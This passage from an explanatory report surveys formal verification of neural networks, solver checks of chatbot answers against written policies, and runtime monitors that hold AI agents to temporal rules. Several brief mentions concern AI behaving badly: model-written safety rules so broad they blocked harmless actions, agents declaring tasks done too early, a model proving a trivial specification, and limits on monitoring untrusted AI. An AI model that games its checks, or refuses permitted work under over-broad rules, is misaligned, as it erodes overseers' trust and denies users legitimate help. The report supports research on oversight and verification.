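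Of the 36 refutations, 35 concern the second property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in the same situation. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. These refutations were correct, but the property was stricter than the drone needed. The other refutation exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. The solver's output is the same in both cases, so an engineer has to decide whether to change the network or the specification.

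Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same for every input within a distance δ of a chosen point. For one such point, they found an input within δ = 0.05 that changes the advisory, and proved that no input within 0.025 does. Each proof covers only the inputs near one point. They proved a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks, partly because this requires comparing two copies of the network.

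### The 2026 verification competition

Verification tools have improved greatly since then, and an annual competition compares them on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total.

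Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and refuted 47, and the problems included the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a more precise form of the range calculation with splitting. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
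| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%), left 208 undecided (6%) and gave one wrong answer. These shares depend heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of them came from the sentence classifiers, and the team that proposed the vision transformers had removed the easy problems and those with known counterexamples.

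The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. The tool decided every problem for the largest network in the table, where some properties allow only a single pixel to change, but left 77 problems undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the ones in the competition had only two or three layers.

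A "proved" verdict is also hard to check. A tool called ACT returned that verdict for all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, and got full marks because the competition's rules count a proof as correct unless someone finds a valid counterexample. All 200 verdicts may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. To catch such errors, some benchmark designers include problems whose answers they already know or hide counterexamples that are hard to find. The winner's only wrong answer came on a benchmark of this kind that its own team had proposed. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

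The judges marked none of the answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, as wrong. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A separate proof checker would be especially useful for a tool like this, because users could then trust a result without trusting the code that produced it.

### When the computer rounds

The proof for the two-input network assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a network adds its two inputs, which can be at most 0.1 and 0.2. A proof in exact arithmetic that the output never exceeds 0.3 would be valid, but a program using standard double-precision arithmetic would return 0.30000000000000004 for the largest inputs.

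Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large. They say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

Rounding also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke a property only within a small tolerance. This in effect changed the property, so one tool could prove it while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly, and the judges compute the output with a fixed program. If that output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that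 the verdict on an extremely close case can still depend on how the network is run.

A proof about a drone's neural network must hold for the arithmetic of the computer on board, including its rounding. One precaution is to prove a slightly stricter property than required, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The developers of the verification tool PyRAT say it allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

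### Proofs as evidence for aviation regulators

Collins Aerospace has explored using such proofs in certification with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. According to Cofer's slides on the project (2023), Collins proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way that a developer might in future show it has met a requirement, for a set of key certification objectives validated by EASA. This is a company's account of its own project, and it falls well short of a regulator approving a particular network based on a proof.

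Cofer separates two properties that a certifier might ask about, stability and robustness. Stability concerns small disturbances around the training data and is close to the local robustness that Reluplex tested. Robustness, in Cofer's sense, concerns inputs near the edge of the system's design conditions and resembles the tests with abnormal inputs in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard.

The project's example was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins has also submitted networks of this kind to the competition, along with properties to prove or refute, such as "if the inputs are in these ranges, the estimate is in that range". Seven tools decided all 62 problems, proving 45 and refuting 17. Maintenance estimates are a sensible place to start because an engineer can state in numbers what a reasonable answer is.

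The properties checked for the ACAS Xu networks relate measurements to advisories. They don't cover sensor errors, how the aircraft responds or what the intruder does next, so even a full set of proofs wouldn't show that following the advisories avoids collisions. Katz and colleagues suggest verifying that by combining their method with an earlier analysis of the lookup table.

### Which claims about language models are precise enough?

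An ACAS Xu input is five numbers with a physical meaning, and engineers can say which advisories are wrong in a given region of the input space. They can rarely write a formula for a bad answer from a language model, which takes text as input.

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest. One of their tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Each problem starts with a sentence and generated variations that have the same meaning, all converted into lists of 30 numbers. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the smallest box containing the resulting points.

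The proof applies only to points inside the box, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside it. The proof therefore doesn't show that the classifier recognises the question however someone phrases it. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be an input that no user could type. The best tools refuted 61% of these properties, but that doesn't measure how often real users would get a wrong result. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

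*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether a complete language model, GPT-2, still predicts the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it cut the share of cases certified for one size of change from 54% to 40%. A factor chosen because it worked in tests gives weaker assurance than a proof. The changes may also be too small to correspond to any different text.

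Claims about language models therefore vary in how ready they are for a proof:

| Claim | Is there a precise specification? |
|---|---|
| The filter deletes every reply that contains a word on this list | Yes, for the filter's code |
| The predicted next word is the same for every input within this distance | Yes, for the network |
| The model never gives dangerous medical advice | No, until someone defines "dangerous" for every possible conversation |

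Researchers disagree about how far the last kind of claim can be made precise. The PLDI keynote abstract *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and "catastrophic conversational risks". It promises stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is more sceptical. It notes that proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI go far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for bridges, by adding a formal safety specification. A certificate about catastrophic conversations is only as good as its definition of a catastrophe, which is itself hard to translate from ordinary language into logic.

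### Proofs about code

Ordinary software is often easier to specify. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items it was given, in order. Anthropic's October 2026 proofs about 123 software libraries prove claims of this kind, about what the code does, which hold whether or not a language model ever uses the libraries.

AI has made such proofs easier to write. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps in tools such as Lean, though it still needed a person to manage the project. The proof checker verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Someone still has to read the specification, because a model that writes both the specification and the proof could prove something true but trivial.

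Formal verification can also find errors that a model misses when it reviews the code directly. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The company was checking its own product, and a few bugs don't show which method finds more overall.

AI safety researchers are interested in these proofs because protections around a model depend on ordinary software. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed experts on formal methods for AI safety in 2026, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces research on whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI says "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot",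 referring to a program for secure remote login. The same post warns that a proof connects code to its specification but not the specification to the world. A proof that SSH rejects every invalid login could help keep a model out of a server, but it would not cover a model that someone had given a valid password.

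## Checking an AI system's answers against written rules

Many chatbot answers only have to follow a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules or a company's leave handbook. These policies consist largely of if-then statements, which are much easier to put into logic than a rule like "never give dangerous medical advice". A solver can then check each answer against the policy before the user reads it. This method can't catch every bad answer a chatbot might give, because nobody can write a formula that covers them all.

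Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has offered all customers a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which a person can review and correct. Each time the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into facts and a claim, and a solver compares both with the rules.

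### Four outcomes for one answer

Suppose a leave handbook contains two rules. AWS uses the first as an example in its documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, and the second is an invented addition:

1. *If an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.*
2. *If an employee is on probation, the employee is not eligible for parental leave.*

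Write R for the rules, F for the facts in the question and A for the chatbot's answer. The outcome depends on up to three solver tests, in this order:

- **R and F.** If they cannot all be true together, the outcome is IMPOSSIBLE. This test comes first because every answer follows from contradictory premises.
- **R, F and A.** If they cannot all be true together, the answer contradicts the policy and the outcome is INVALID.
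- **R, F and ¬A.** If they cannot all be true together, the answer follows from the policy and the outcome is VALID.

If all three combinations are possible, the answer is compatible with the policy but not implied by it, and the outcome is SATISFIABLE. VALID, INVALID and SATISFIABLE correspond to supported, contradicted and undetermined. The two handbook rules can produce all four outcomes:

| Facts in the question | Chatbot's answer | Outcome |
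|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | "You are eligible" | VALID |
| Full-time, 18 months | "You are not eligible" | INVALID |
| Full-time, 8 months | "You are not eligible" | SATISFIABLE |
| Full-time, 18 months, on probation | Either | IMPOSSIBLE |

The result in the third row isn't VALID because rule 1 only describes who is eligible, and the solver doesn't make the closed-world assumption that everyone else is ineligible. This may be surprising, since most people would read the handbook as excluding someone with eight months' service. To get VALID, someone has to add the rule that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible. The handbook probably means this, but a person who knows the company's policy should confirm it.

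In the last row, rule 1 makes the employee eligible and rule 2 makes them ineligible. The solver doesn't detect this conflict if the employee doesn't mention probation. Instead, it deduces from the two rules that the employee is *not* on probation, and returns VALID for "You are eligible". An employee who is on probation would then get a doubtful answer marked VALID, so the absence of IMPOSSIBLE doesn't show that the rules are consistent in every situation.

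An and colleagues found a real clash of this kind in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy rules out refunds near the start for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned the earlier statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the outcome was IMPOSSIBLE.

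For a SATISFIABLE answer, the system also returns one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether they can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The visit costs $35.75 at the ordinary senior discount, but the park also sells credits at $0.60 that count as $1 each. Although using credits reduces the discount, a visitor who buys 15 pays only $35.34 in total. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the "no", while the solver found the cheaper way to pay.

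Even SATISFIABLE seems too generous for the answer "no". The visitor asked whether they *could* get in, so "no" is wrong if they can afford even one way of paying. The formula only represents whether a particular way of paying gets the visitor in, so the translation lost the meaning of "can".

### When the translation fails

AWS lists three further outcomes for cases in which the system has no reliable translation to check or cannot finish the check:

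- **TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS:** the language models disagree about what the text means. The system returns up to two of their readings, with scenarios that show how they differ.
- **NO_TRANSLATIONS:** some or all of the text doesn't correspond to anything in the policy's vocabulary.
- **TOO_COMPLEX:** the text or the policy is more than the system can process. Exponents and irrational numbers can also cause this. As with a solver's "unknown", the remedy is a simpler input, not more facts.

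To detect ambiguity, several models (three in the published tests) translate the text independently. A solver checks whether their translations mean the same thing, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. By default, An and colleagues require all three to agree.

However, the models can agree on a wrong translation. AWS warns that if the description of a variable called "tenureMonths" is vague, models may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. If all three entered 2, the confidence score would be perfect, and the solver would correctly apply the rules to an employee with two months' service instead of two years'.

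A VALID outcome also covers only the text that the models translated. In AWS's example, a student argues that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the outcome may be VALID. The system will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but a developer whose program reads only the verdict will miss it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks report their findings but do not block answers, so the developer's program must determine what happens next.

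### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), has the figure in its title but doesn't explain how it was measured.

The nearest published figure is the 99.4% "soundness" that An and colleagues report. A sound check, as defined earlier, *never* supports a false claim. An and colleagues use the word for a rate:

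*soundness = 1 − (wrong VALID outcomes / all decisions)*

An and colleagues tested 563 answers to questions about written policies three times each, for 1,689 decisions in total. The system marked a wrong answer VALID in ten of them, which gives a score of 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). A program that never returned VALID would score 100% on this measure, as An and colleagues recognise, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approved. Recall was 14.9% (169 out of 1,131). The claim of "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" therefore means that under 1% of decisions wrongly approved an answer, not that the system recognises 99% of correct responses.

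A customer who reads an approved answer might care more about how often approved answers are wrong. For Amazon's system this was 10 out of 179, or 5.6%. The same data allow a comparison with language models acting as judges, which read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without any logic:

| Method | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 5.6% |
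| Amazon's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 7.3% |

Approvals from Amazon's system were somewhat more reliable, but Claude approved nearly four times as many correct answers. Some of the difference in reliability may come from Amazon's system being more selective rather than from its use of logic. A fairer test would make Claude equally selective, for example by raising its confidence threshold until it approved only 15% of the correct answers. An and colleagues don't report such a test.

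They defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection in industries such as banking, and that a rejected answer can go to an employee or back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved. Of the revised answers to 14 questions that the source documents didn't answer, one was still marked VALID, compared with 9 to 14 for the other methods they tried.

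The main test used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a separate test on Ryanair's policy, several hours of human corrections raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from 2 out of 13 to none out of 20. However, the people who made the corrections had already seen about two thirds of the test questions. Twenty approvals is also a small sample, since a system that gets one approval in ten wrong would still get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time.

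### A solver and its rivals on clinical rules

Amazon's figures combine translation errors with any errors from the rest of the system. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) avoids the translation problem by starting with rules already in a formal language. These explicit rules can surround an AI system in healthcare and decide, for example, how urgently a patient needs attention. The researchers work at Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

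They created 832 test items, each with a small set of rules and a safety property. One property is that the rules never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. Another is that a social need recorded at one appointment stays on the patient's file until someone resolves it. The rules violate the property in 612 items and always satisfy it in the other 220. They established this without a solver, using a program that tried every possible input or, for items that cover a series of appointments, explored every state the rules could reach.

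The solver searched each item for a situation in which the rules break the property. If it found one, another program ran the rules on that situation to confirm the violation. The researchers gave the same items to two language models and also ran 1,000 random tests on each:

| Method | Violations found | False alarms | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 of 612 | 0 of 220 | 0.003 seconds |
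| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 of 612 | 0 of 220 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as judge | 602 of 612 | 11 of 220 | 30.2 seconds |
| Random tests | 569 of 612 | 0 of 220 | 0.004 seconds |

Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. The solver and the language-model judge each found all 20, and random testing found 18. Agreement among the physicians was low, with a kappa of 0.22. They mostly missed violations that required many conditions to occur at once.

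The design favoured the solver. Every item was finite and in a form the solver could decide, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. The items were also small enough for a program to try every possibility. The researchers obtained the correct answers this way, so brute force would have scored 100% too. Real clinical rules may involve far more combinations, and the study didn't test a system in use.

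Random testing is weakest when violations are rare. If one input in 10,000 breaks a rule, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of including one. A good tester would target dangerous drug pairs and borderline readings rather than choose inputs at random. The physicians had to trace interactions between formal rules using only clinical reasoning, which is a poor test of how well they would spot a dangerous recommendation for a real patient.

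GPT-5.5 had an easier task than a deployed safety filter because it received a clean list of rules instead of a conversation. Still, the researchers predicted before the study that the solver would find more violations than the judge, and they report that it did not. A hospital that only wants to find mistakes in rules like these could use either the solver or the judge.

The solver's advantage on the 220 items without violations was that it returned a proof covering every possible input for each one, while GPT-5.5 returned only a judgement, though a correct one every time. The proof can still be misreported by the program around the solver. The researchers found that their program was reporting some timeouts as "holds", so it marked claims as "supported" when the result was "unknown". They caught the error because they already had the correct answers, which a hospital checking its own rules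 would not have.

### Asking a language model for the facts

A solver treats the facts it is given as true. If an employee tells the leave chatbot that they are full-time, Amazon's check treats them as full-time. An employer could look that up in its personnel records, but other facts, such as whether a drug is addictive, are general knowledge. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the source for such facts in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*.

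For each statement, the model answers separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The pair of answers gives one of Belnap's four values. In one example, a model can neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whether one counts Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers, so the statement gets the value "neither".

Allen and colleagues tested this on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half of them correct, with six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements. Asking two questions raised macro-F1 by 0.062 over asking the model once whether the answer was true. But the models gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of the pairs, because the method abstains when the value is "both" or "neither".

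The six points may overstate the benefit, because the new method was scored only on the pairs where it reached a verdict, while the single-question method had to judge all of them. If the skipped pairs were harder than average, skipping them would raise the score even if the extra question didn't help in any other way. A better comparison would also let the single-question method skip about 46% of the pairs, for instance those where its repeated answers disagreed.

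The values also depend heavily on the model. On one of the two datasets, GPT models produced "both" for 59% of statements and almost never produced "neither", while Claude models produced "both" for about 20% and "neither" for about 30%. The facts were the same, so an auditor who saw "conflicting" on a report would need to know whether the conflict came from the evidence or from the model.

The method is more informative when the model checks conclusions from another source. Allen and colleagues wrote a small database on medication safety with 28 rules and 200 facts about particular drugs, and deliberately made some of the rules wrong. One wrong rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. A program used the rules to derive 712 further statements, such as "Valium is not addictive", and GPT-4o evaluated each one.

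This produced 92 conflicts between the database and the model, including these:

| Conclusion from the rules | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| An opioid is not addictive | 25 |
| An antipsychotic has no effect on metabolism | 15 |
| A beta-blocker is safe for people with asthma | 11 |
| A benzodiazepine is not addictive | 11 |

One wrong rule produces a conflict for every drug in its class, so the 92 conflicts come from fewer than 92 separate mistakes. Correcting the four rules behind these rows would remove 62 of the conflicts. The total also doesn't show how many wrong conclusions GPT-4o accepted. But a consistency check on the database alone could miss the errors found here, because "opioids are not addictive" is false but doesn't contradict anything else in the file.

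When Amazon's system finds a conflict, it returns IMPOSSIBLE without evaluating the answer. Allen and colleagues instead use a logic in which a conflict about whether Valium is addictive doesn't affect the conclusion that it is a sedative. The phrase "sound and complete" in their paper's title describes this reasoning, not the model's answers.

### Right derivations from wrong translations

A mistranslated rule has the same effect as a false fact, and the solver cannot detect it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) distinguishes omission, mistranslation and fabrication, in which the formula contains something that the original text doesn't support. Each could happen to rule 1 of the leave policy:

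| Error | What the translation does | Answer that wrongly becomes VALID |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Drops "full-time" | A part-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible |
| Mistranslation | Replaces "and" with "or" | A full-time employee with two months' service is eligible |
| Fabrication | Adds "the employee is eligible" as a rule | Any employee is eligible |

The last error puts the conclusion among the premises, so the solver can "prove" it immediately. AWS's documentation warns policy authors against writing this rule.

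Recent measurements of translation error rates vary widely. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), language models produced 3,000 translations into first-order logic, which has symbols for "every" and "some". Of these, 692 (23.1%) matched the reference translation. Another 1,288 were malformed, which matters less because a program rejects them automatically. The remaining 1,020 were well-formed but did not match the reference, and a solver would have accepted them. Some sentences are ambiguous even to people. "Some nurse checks every chart" can mean that one nurse checks them all, or that every chart has a nurse who checks it.

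Newer models do much better at translating mathematical statements into Lean, the task examined in *Beyond Compilation* (2026). Based on human audits, an estimated 30% of one system's translations and 11% of another's were unfaithful, even though Lean accepted them as well-formed. Reviewers found errors in only 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers looked for errors only among translations that an automated judge had rejected, and the judge could have missed others. Most of the judge's rejections were mistaken, as only 1 of 25 for GPT-6 Astra and 3 of 29 for Opus 5.5 were real translation errors.

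Policies are harder to formalize than mathematics in one respect, because a sentence may not determine which formula its author meant. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had Claude Opus 4.6 translate 64 security properties for AWS's cloud services into formulas several times each. For 44 properties, all the translations were equivalent. For five of the other 20, the most common translation was too weak and would have let a violation pass.

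One of the properties requires every method (a type of request) in a web service to have logging turned on. Four of the ten translations meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". The first version accepts a configuration that lists no methods and so logs nothing, which AWS treats as a violation.

Acar and Goldweber's alternative uses a solver to rank the translations from strictest to loosest. A language model then compares neighbouring versions and judges whether the extra situations allowed by the looser one still satisfy the original sentence. If the model is unsure, the method keeps the stricter version. The method chose no unsafe formula for the 20 properties on which translations differed, but a larger test on 152 other statements found at least three. Acar and Goldweber report accuracy only for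 the 20 properties, so their results don't measure how often translations agree and are all wrong, which is the error that Amazon's confidence score would miss.

Other methods also look for disagreement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found hidden ambiguities in medical-device requirements by translating them repeatedly. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They treat agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. It is weaker evidence against omissions, because if the first translation drops an exception, the English version and the second formula will probably lack it too.

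There is no agreed standard for judging whether a claim has been correctly translated into a checkable form. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to do this translation.

A second formula, called a safety property and written separately to state what the rules must achieve, can catch some of the errors that repeated translation misses. The clinical researchers tried this on three published medical guidelines. One calls for urgent treatment of a pregnant patient if sustained blood pressure reaches 160 for the upper reading *or* 110 for the lower. When they deliberately changed "or" to "and" in the rules, the solver checked them against the safety property and found a case in which a patient with one dangerous reading would go untreated. It found this case only because the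 safety property still contained "or". Someone who had misread the guideline might well have made the same mistake in both formulas.

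## Monitoring a running agent against a rule about time

Amazon's checks each cover a single answer. An AI agent acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or moving money, and some of its rules concern the order of those actions. Paying a refund may be fine after a manager has approved it but a serious breach before then. A monitor checks such a rule by reading the agent's events as they occur and reporting whether the agent has kept it. The verdict covers only the run it observes, whereas a proof about an ACAS Xu network covers every input in a region. The monitor also has to report during the run, when later events could still break or fulfil the rule.

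### Three rules in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". It treats a run as a sequence of events, called a trace, and each basic statement is true or false at each event. Two of its operators are enough for many rules:

- **G p** ("globally"): p is true now and at every later event.
- **F p** ("finally"): p is true now or at some later event.

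Three rules for an agent that handles refunds might then read as follows, where the arrow means "if... then":

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent never makes a payment without prior approval | G(payment → approved) |
| The agent eventually files its report | F report |
| The agent eventually answers every request | G(request → F answer) |

In the first formula, "approved" is true at a payment only if someone approved that particular payment earlier. A looser formula, "no payment until there has been an approval", would let one approval cover every later payment.

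Pnueli's logic describes runs that go on forever, but a monitor has only the events so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define a three-valued version for this situation, called LTL3. Given the events so far, a rule is:

- **true** if every possible continuation satisfies it
- **false** if no possible continuation satisfies it
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

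These values correspond to supported, contradicted and undetermined. The definition applies the idea behind supervaluation to time, with future events as the gaps to fill. A run of five events shows how the rules differ:

| Event | Payment rule | Report rule | Request rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A customer requests a refund | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2. A manager approves it | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
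| 3. The agent pays it and answers the customer | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 4. The agent files its report | inconclusive | true | inconclusive |
| 5. The agent pays a second refund, which nobody approved | false | true | inconclusive |

After four events the agent has made no unapproved payment, but the next event could be one, so the monitor can't yet confirm the payment rule. Event 5 breaks the rule, and no later event can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore refute this rule on an unfinished run but never confirm it. If a vendor's dashboard shows a green light beside "never pays without approval", the light can only mean that the monitor has detected no violation so far.

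By contrast, the report rule can be confirmed but never shown to be broken. Event 4 confirms it permanently, and until then the agent could still file the report, however long it has already taken.

The verdict on the request rule stays inconclusive however long the run continues, because the agent could still answer every open request and all future ones, or a new request could arrive and wait forever. To get a verdict from an unfinished run, someone has to change the rule, for instance to "the agent answers every request within 24 hours". A monitor can refute that rule as soon as one request has gone unanswered for 24 hours, although it still can't confirm it while new requests may arrive.

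LTL3 counts every sequence of events as a possible continuation, including ones the agent can't produce. If someone deletes the tool that files reports, the verdict on the report rule stays inconclusive, even though the agent can no longer follow the rule.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor limited to true and false would mislead people, because it would have to give one of those verdicts before events had settled whether the payment rule held. An LTL3 monitor gives a verdict of true or false at the first event that determines it, and never withdraws that verdict. A program can build the monitor from the formula as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and stores only the current one. For a standard collection of specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

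### Presumably true and presumably false

"Inconclusive" gives an operator little to act on, since it covers both an agent with no open requests and one that has ignored a customer. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split it into two values. They call them "possibly true" and "possibly false", though other writers use "presumably". The monitor chooses between them by working out what the verdict would be if the run stopped now:

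| After event | Payment rule | Report rule | Request rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false |
| 2 | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false |
| 3 | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true |
| 4 | presumably true | true | presumably true |
| 5 | false | true | presumably true |

The verdict on the request rule now shows whether a customer is waiting. "Presumably" describes the run so far and doesn't predict what the agent will do. The verdict is "presumably false" whether a request has been waiting for a second or a year.

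Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider object that the four-valued logic can return "presumably true" after every event of a run that breaks the rule. Suppose an agent must eventually settle on one of two suppliers and stay with it, but instead alternates between them forever. If the run stopped after any order, the agent would have settled on the supplier it had just used, so the verdict is always "presumably true".

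The request formula also doesn't connect answers to requests, and neither set of values can fix this. If ten customers are waiting and the agent answers one, the verdict changes to "presumably true". A better formula has a variable for the request and requires a separate answer for each one. Several monitors for AI agents use rules of this kind.

### AgentSpec: rules that respond to an event

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler language than LTL. Each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, the monitor asks the user to confirm. Conditions can refer to earlier events, and the end of a task can trigger a rule. This is enough to express the payment rule and to check at the end of a task that the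 agent has filed its report.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. The first, which writes and runs code, received 750 instructions to do risky things, such as copy sensitive files. It planned to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). But Wang and colleagues report detection in "over 90%" of cases. The difference may come from two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs without the flaw that the instructions asked for. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%.

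The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. Every instruction in this test was meant to be risky, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. With the rules on, it carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third drove a car, and the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent and 10 seconds for the robot. When a rule asks the user, the wait for a reply adds to the delay.

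People wrote these rules already knowing the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a few examples, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases. Some were too broad, including a rule against dangerous pouring that stopped the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

### MENTOR: holding the agent to unfinished duties

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses LTL itself. A language model translates a company's manual into formulas once, and a monitor then checks every tool call against them before it runs. In a travel-booking example, one formula forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance, and another requires the agent to eventually make a successful booking. The monitor tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

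The second formula has the same form as the report rule, so the monitor can't refute it while the agent is still working. MENTOR therefore controls when the run ends. If the agent says it is done before it has a booking, the monitor keeps the run going and suggests the next step. This doesn't guarantee a booking, because on one set of tasks the monitor let the agent stop after 25 tool calls even if it had unfulfilled duties.

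Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted the tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five runs:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

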